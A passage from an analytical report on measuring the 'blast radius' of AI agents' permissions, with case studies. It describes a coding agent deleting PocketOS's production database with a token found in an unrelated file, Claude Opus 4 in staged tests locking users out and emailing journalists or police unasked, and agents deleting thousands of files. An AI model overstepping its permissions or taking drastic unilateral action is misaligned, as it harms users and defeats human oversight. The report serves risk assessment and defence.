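Michael Scott, the security chief of Immuta, which sells data access controls, suggests asking vendors to show what happens when an authorised agent requests data it doesn't need for its task (interview in Help Net Security, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, October 2026). The product may prevent the access or only report it afterwards. A report can help the firm respond, but by then the agent has the data.

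Scott also says that firms should trust an agent less than the person using it, because agents may do a task in ways that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. If the agent has its own identity instead of an employee's login, it can have fewer permissions than the employee, and the firm can tell from its records which of them took an action.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*, also from October 2026, describes products that take a similar approach. Microsoft gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs for an approved task, and those permissions expire when the task ends. The agent can't get authority that its user lacks. Under set C, this rule would stop an employee from using the agent to read a file that the employee isn't allowed to open, provided the system can identify who is asking.

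Microsoft's software can also reduce an agent's permissions during a task. For example, if an agent that handles expenses reads suspicious instructions and then tries to do something unrelated, the software could stop it from approving expenses but let it continue reviewing them. This works only if the software detects the problem in time, so a worst-case estimate should use the permissions the agent had at the start.

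### Declared and tested reach

A firm can also report an agent's declared reach next to its tested reach. Declared reach is what the permissions allow on paper. Tested reach is what the agent managed to affect when testers tried to make it do as much as possible. A report on set C might include the following, if the agent also had access to the shared folder with the backup key:

| Action | Declared reach | Tested reach | What the firm should do |
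|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer files | 50,000 | 50,000 | Use this figure |
| Issue refunds | $0 | $500, through a colleague | Add a check, or count the refunds |
| Open the backup store | No | Yes, with the key in the folder | Revoke the key and test again |
| Email staff | 400 | 390 | Use 400 unless it finds what blocked the other ten |

When a test succeeds, the firm knows that a route exists. A failed test is much weaker evidence that no route exists, because a better model or a more patient tester might have succeeded. The firm should therefore use the larger of the two figures unless it can identify the control that explains the difference. It should also record which model it tested and repeat the tests when that model changes.

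If an attack works on one agent, the testers should try it on the others that use the same model. If it works on several, the firm should count everything those agents can reach as one combined blast radius.

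## Whether the measure predicts real harm

A test can show that an agent is able to do something, but not that firms whose agents have a large blast radius lose more than other firms. To find that out, researchers would have to first estimate the blast radius of many agents and later compare the estimates with the firms' losses. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Researchers have only incidents that became public, tests with staged evidence, and two large studies of how people use agents.

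### What would validate the measure

A blast radius is meant to be an upper limit, so one way to test it is to look for losses that exceed it. A single larger loss shows that the estimate was wrong, as when an agent reaches a system that nobody authorised it to touch, but it takes many smaller losses to give much support to the estimates. If the chance that an incident exceeds its estimate is p, the chance that n incidents all stay within their estimates is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 30 incidents without a larger loss, p could still be as high as 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 such incidents.

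A firm could pass this check by estimating that every agent can destroy the whole company, so the estimates must also rank agents correctly. One test is to take every pair of agents that both had an incident and count how often the agent with the larger estimate caused the larger loss. Guessing would be right half the time. The measure should also predict losses better than simpler measures, such as the number of tools an agent has or the size of the firm, since a large firm probably loses more from almost any incident.

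Blast radius predicts different things depending on how the firm states it. A list of what the agent can reach predicts which systems an incident could touch, while a weighted score predicts only how agents rank by harm. A loss figure predicts an amount of money, and separate measures predict an amount for each kind of harm. The same incident can therefore confirm one of these predictions and contradict another.

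Safeguards make the comparison harder, because firms tend to watch their most dangerous agents most closely. If a manager approves every database deletion but nobody checks emails, agents that can delete databases may cause less harm than agents that can only send emails. The measure would then seem to rank them in the wrong order. To avoid this, a firm could run two copies of an agent with the same safeguards and decide at random which copy gets the larger permission set. It would also have to record how much work each copy finished, since tighter permissions can reduce the amount an agent gets done.

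### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, running in the code editor Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it encountered mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single request. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored in the same volume.

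Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He blames Railway for giving every token full authority. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. These limits restrict only where a token works, so a token limited to one project could presumably still have deleted that project's data.

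The table shows what PocketOS might have estimated beforehand, first with the token as Crane understood it and then with its real permissions.

| View | Token as understood | Token as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Domain settings | Everything in the Railway account, including the backups in each volume |
| Weighted score | Low | 0.88, using Muruaga's example ratings for a production database |
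| Loss | Cost of a website that is unreachable until someone restores the domains | Cost of permanently losing at least three months of bookings |
| Separate measures | A short outage | A long outage for every customer, and three months of records destroyed |

All four views are wrong in the middle column, so finding out what the token could do mattered more than choosing the right view. The route from the file to the token to the database is obvious in hindsight, but PocketOS could have found it beforehand only by searching every file the agent could open and checking what each credential in them allowed.

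The right-hand column was partly too pessimistic. Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving at rental businesses to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer sets up its own.

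There was therefore an outage, but the data was not permanently lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry dated the same day as Crane's announcement, lists "significant data loss". A researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that an estimate of permanent loss had been accurate. The entry in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* mentions that Railway helped to recover the data. tianpan.co's *Agent Blast Radius* calls the blast radius "total" and leaves out the recovery.

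Whether that estimate was too high depends on which safeguards it should count. PocketOS didn't know about the offsite copies and couldn't restore them itself, so it had good reason to leave them out, as a property insurer might leave out sprinklers when estimating fire damage. Muruaga's score also depends on the firm's target recovery time. A firm that needs its data back within a day would still rate this deletion as almost irreversible. A firm that could wait a week might lower that rating from 0.9 to 0.2, which would reduce the database's score from 0.88 to 0.60.

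Another Railway customer had made a similar mistake eleven days earlier, without press coverage. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked for help after deleting the wrong production volume with the same type of request while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied, consistent with the company's documentation, that such deletions were immediate and permanent. There is no public record that this customer got the data back. The same permission therefore led to a temporary loss in one case and apparently a permanent loss in the other. Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and the attention may have helped get the data back.

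Railway has since made deletions through this route reversible for 48 hours, and it now delays deleting the backups too. An agent with the same token would have a smaller blast radius, provided somebody noticed the deletion in that time.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, thieves stole data from customers of Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. They used Drift's OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password. According to Google's account of the breach, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thieves used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

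The thieves had Drift's tokens and could act without its language model, so they didn't need to deceive the model, and a filter for hostile messages would have made no difference. ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach* traces the breach to a compromise of Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The case therefore tests whether credentials limit harm, but it doesn't measure how often a chat agent would misuse them.

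For a company that used Drift, an estimate of reach would have covered the Salesforce records that Drift could open and any mailboxes connected to it. The theft stayed within that estimate for mailboxes. Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts and couldn't have opened any account that wasn't connected to Drift.

The limit on Salesforce was less effective, because the records contained credentials for other systems. The thieves exported the data and searched it for passwords and keys to cloud services. The security company SOCRadar reports that Cloudflare found 104 of its own internal tokens exposed in the notes of support cases. A list of Drift's permissions would have shown access to those notes, but not to the systems the tokens could unlock. To estimate the full reach before the theft, Cloudflare would have had to search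 its support cases for credentials.

Salesloft's own estimate would have had to include every customer's data. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. According to CPO Magazine, Salesforce said that a "small number of customers" were affected. Both may be right, since 700 is a small share of Salesforce's customers. But the number of organisations exposed is a poor guide to the damage, because a company that lost a contact list counts the same as one that lost the keys to its cloud systems. ThaiCERT describes most of the stolen data as business contact details, such as names, phone numbers and job titles.

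A weighted score has trouble representing a breach as large as Salesloft's. Raising the scope of Muruaga's customer record to the maximum of 1.0 would increase its score from 0.72 to only 0.88, the same as for one company's production database. At its maximum, the scope scale can't distinguish the records of one large firm from those of 700.

There is no public total for the losses, but most of them fell on Drift's customers, so an estimate of what a breach would cost Salesloft would have missed them. Some of the cost depended on what the thieves could reach rather than what they took. Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the service as compromised, so even companies that had lost nothing had to replace credentials and search their logs. If 700 organisations each spent $20,000 on this, the total would be $14 million, not counting any misuse of the stolen records.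 A count of what was within reach predicts costs like these well.

Separate measures would have placed the harm under data, since Drift mainly had access to information. But customers also lost part of the service, because Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August and removed Drift from Salesforce's marketplace. This outage came from the response to the breach, so an estimate based only on what the thieves could do would have missed it.

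### Drastic action in staged scenarios

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes tests in which the model used its permissions in ways its users hadn't asked for. In these tests, the model had access to a command line, instructions to take initiative, and evidence that its users were doing something seriously wrong. It frequently responded with drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement.

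The actual damage was nil, because the scenarios were simulated. Outside a test, the evidence might be false or incomplete, and nobody could unsend an accusation. Each view would have described the possible harm beforehand:

| View | Estimate for an agent with a command line and email |
|---|---|
| Reach | Every account the agent can change, and anyone with an email address |
| Weighted score | 0.78 for external email, using Muruaga's example ratings |
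| Loss | Cost of the lockout, and of any legal claim over a false accusation |
| Separate measures | Accounts locked, hours of lost access, and outsiders contacted |

These estimates would be the same for a model that ignored the evidence. The tests therefore can't show whether the estimates are accurate, but they show that a model may choose a harmful action without an attacker's instructions or a technical error.

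*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) measured how often agents reported various kinds of staged misconduct to outsiders without being asked. The rate varied widely between families of models. It fell when the agent had a more complex task and rose when the instructions encouraged the agent to act morally. It also fell when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it more obvious things to do besides reporting. Because the researchers added the tools and the workflow at the same time, this result doesn't show how much effect the tools alone would have.

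The result still casts some doubt on blast radius as a predictor of real harm. Blast radius measures the worst case, which an extra permission can never reduce. But an extra permission can reduce expected harm if the agent uses it instead of a more harmful one.

Suppose the support assistant has set A and receives a forged security alert. In 20 out of 100 trials, it disables all 400 staff accounts. The firm then gives it a tool for alerting the security team, and the assistant disables the accounts in only 5 out of 100 trials. The worst case is still 400 accounts, but the average falls from 80 accounts per trial to 20. Set inclusion would rank the new permission set above the old one, although the firm is safer with it.

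Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent's underlying model determines its tendency to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful actions. If the whistleblowing result holds for tools alone, then tools also affect the tendency. Those who want the measure to include likelihood could then argue that likelihood can't be left to a separate assessment of the model, because it changes with the permission set.

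### How people use agents

Most agent actions do not resemble these cases. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of its models and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

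Even 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, but if they were spread evenly, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. Most irreversible actions are presumably harmless, since Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. The figure therefore measures how often agents take irreversible actions, not how often they do damage.

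The data also depend on a model's judgement, because Claude classified the calls. Anthropic warns that Claude often marked calls as involving a person when none was involved, so the real share is probably lower. Claude also couldn't tell real work from tests. The category of calls with the highest average risk involved hidden code for stealing access keys, and Anthropic believes that many of these calls were security evaluations. A classifier looking at a single call would also have had trouble with the PocketOS deletion, which was irreversible according to Railway's documentation but turned out to be reversible.

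A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex, where mistakes might be harder to spot. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic believes this shows that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary.

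Users can't interrupt an agent in time to prevent damage that happens quickly. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, five times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is nearly 480 files a second, so a user who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost almost 5,000.

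To study which tools are available to agents, Stein collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. He sorted them into tools that read data, analyse data or change something outside the agent. The last group's share of use rose from 27% to 65% over those 16 months.

Stein measured use by downloads, and had download counts for only about a fifth of the servers that supply the tools. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not that an agent called its tools. The sample also leans towards software developers, who may be experimenting. Most of the tools that change things are for medium-stakes work such as editing files, although Stein found fast growth in tools for financial transactions.

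General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. Their blast radius is especially hard to estimate from a list of tools, because an agent with a browser can do anything allowed by the websites where it is logged in. A firm might record the browser as one tool and overlook the bank account, mailbox and hosting provider that the agent can reach through it.

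Together, the two studies suggest that people increasingly give agents the means to do damage, while irreversible actions remain a small share of what agents do. Neither study can show whether blast radius predicts real harm. Anthropic's sample consists of separate calls and does not include the agents' full permission sets or any losses that followed. Stein's sample covers tools but not the credentials that agents use with them.

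### Incidents that stay private

The public cases are also a biased sample, because people write about mistakes that go badly. Suppose 100 agents each have an estimated blast radius of $1 million and each make one serious mistake. Ninety-five of the mistakes cost $1,000 each, and the other five cost $800,000 each. The average loss is $40,950, or about 4% of the estimate. If only the five expensive mistakes become public, the average loss will appear to be 80% of the estimate, and blast radius will seem to predict the cost of a typical mistake well.

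Agents that never cause an incident are also missing. Many other Railway customers may have kept equally powerful tokens where an agent could find them. Without knowing how many did, nobody can tell from the PocketOS case how dangerous the practice is. The missing agents also make it impossible to tell whether those with the largest blast radius fail more or less often than the rest.

Near misses would help test whether blast radius predicts harm, because they are more common than disasters and show which routes agents actually take. However, there is no public record of near misses involving agents. A firm that notices an agent about to use the wrong token will usually revoke the token and tell nobody outside the firm.

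Hosting companies may already be collecting some of the data. Under Railway's new rule, a customer who deletes a volume by mistake can cancel the deletion within 48 hours. Under the old rule, each of these deletions would have been permanent, or at least very hard to reverse. If Railway recorded the type of token behind each request and whether an agent was using it, the company could compare how often broad and narrow tokens lead to deletions that customers regret. It would also need to know how many tokens of each type were in use, and the comparison would leave out customers who noticed the mistake after the 48 hours had passed.

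A firm can begin with its own agents. Before giving an agent a new permission, it can write down the largest loss it expects for each kind of harm, the safeguards it is relying on, and the model the agent uses. When something goes wrong, it can record the loss that day and again after any recovery. PocketOS would have recorded three months of missing bookings on the Saturday and, by the Monday, apparently none.
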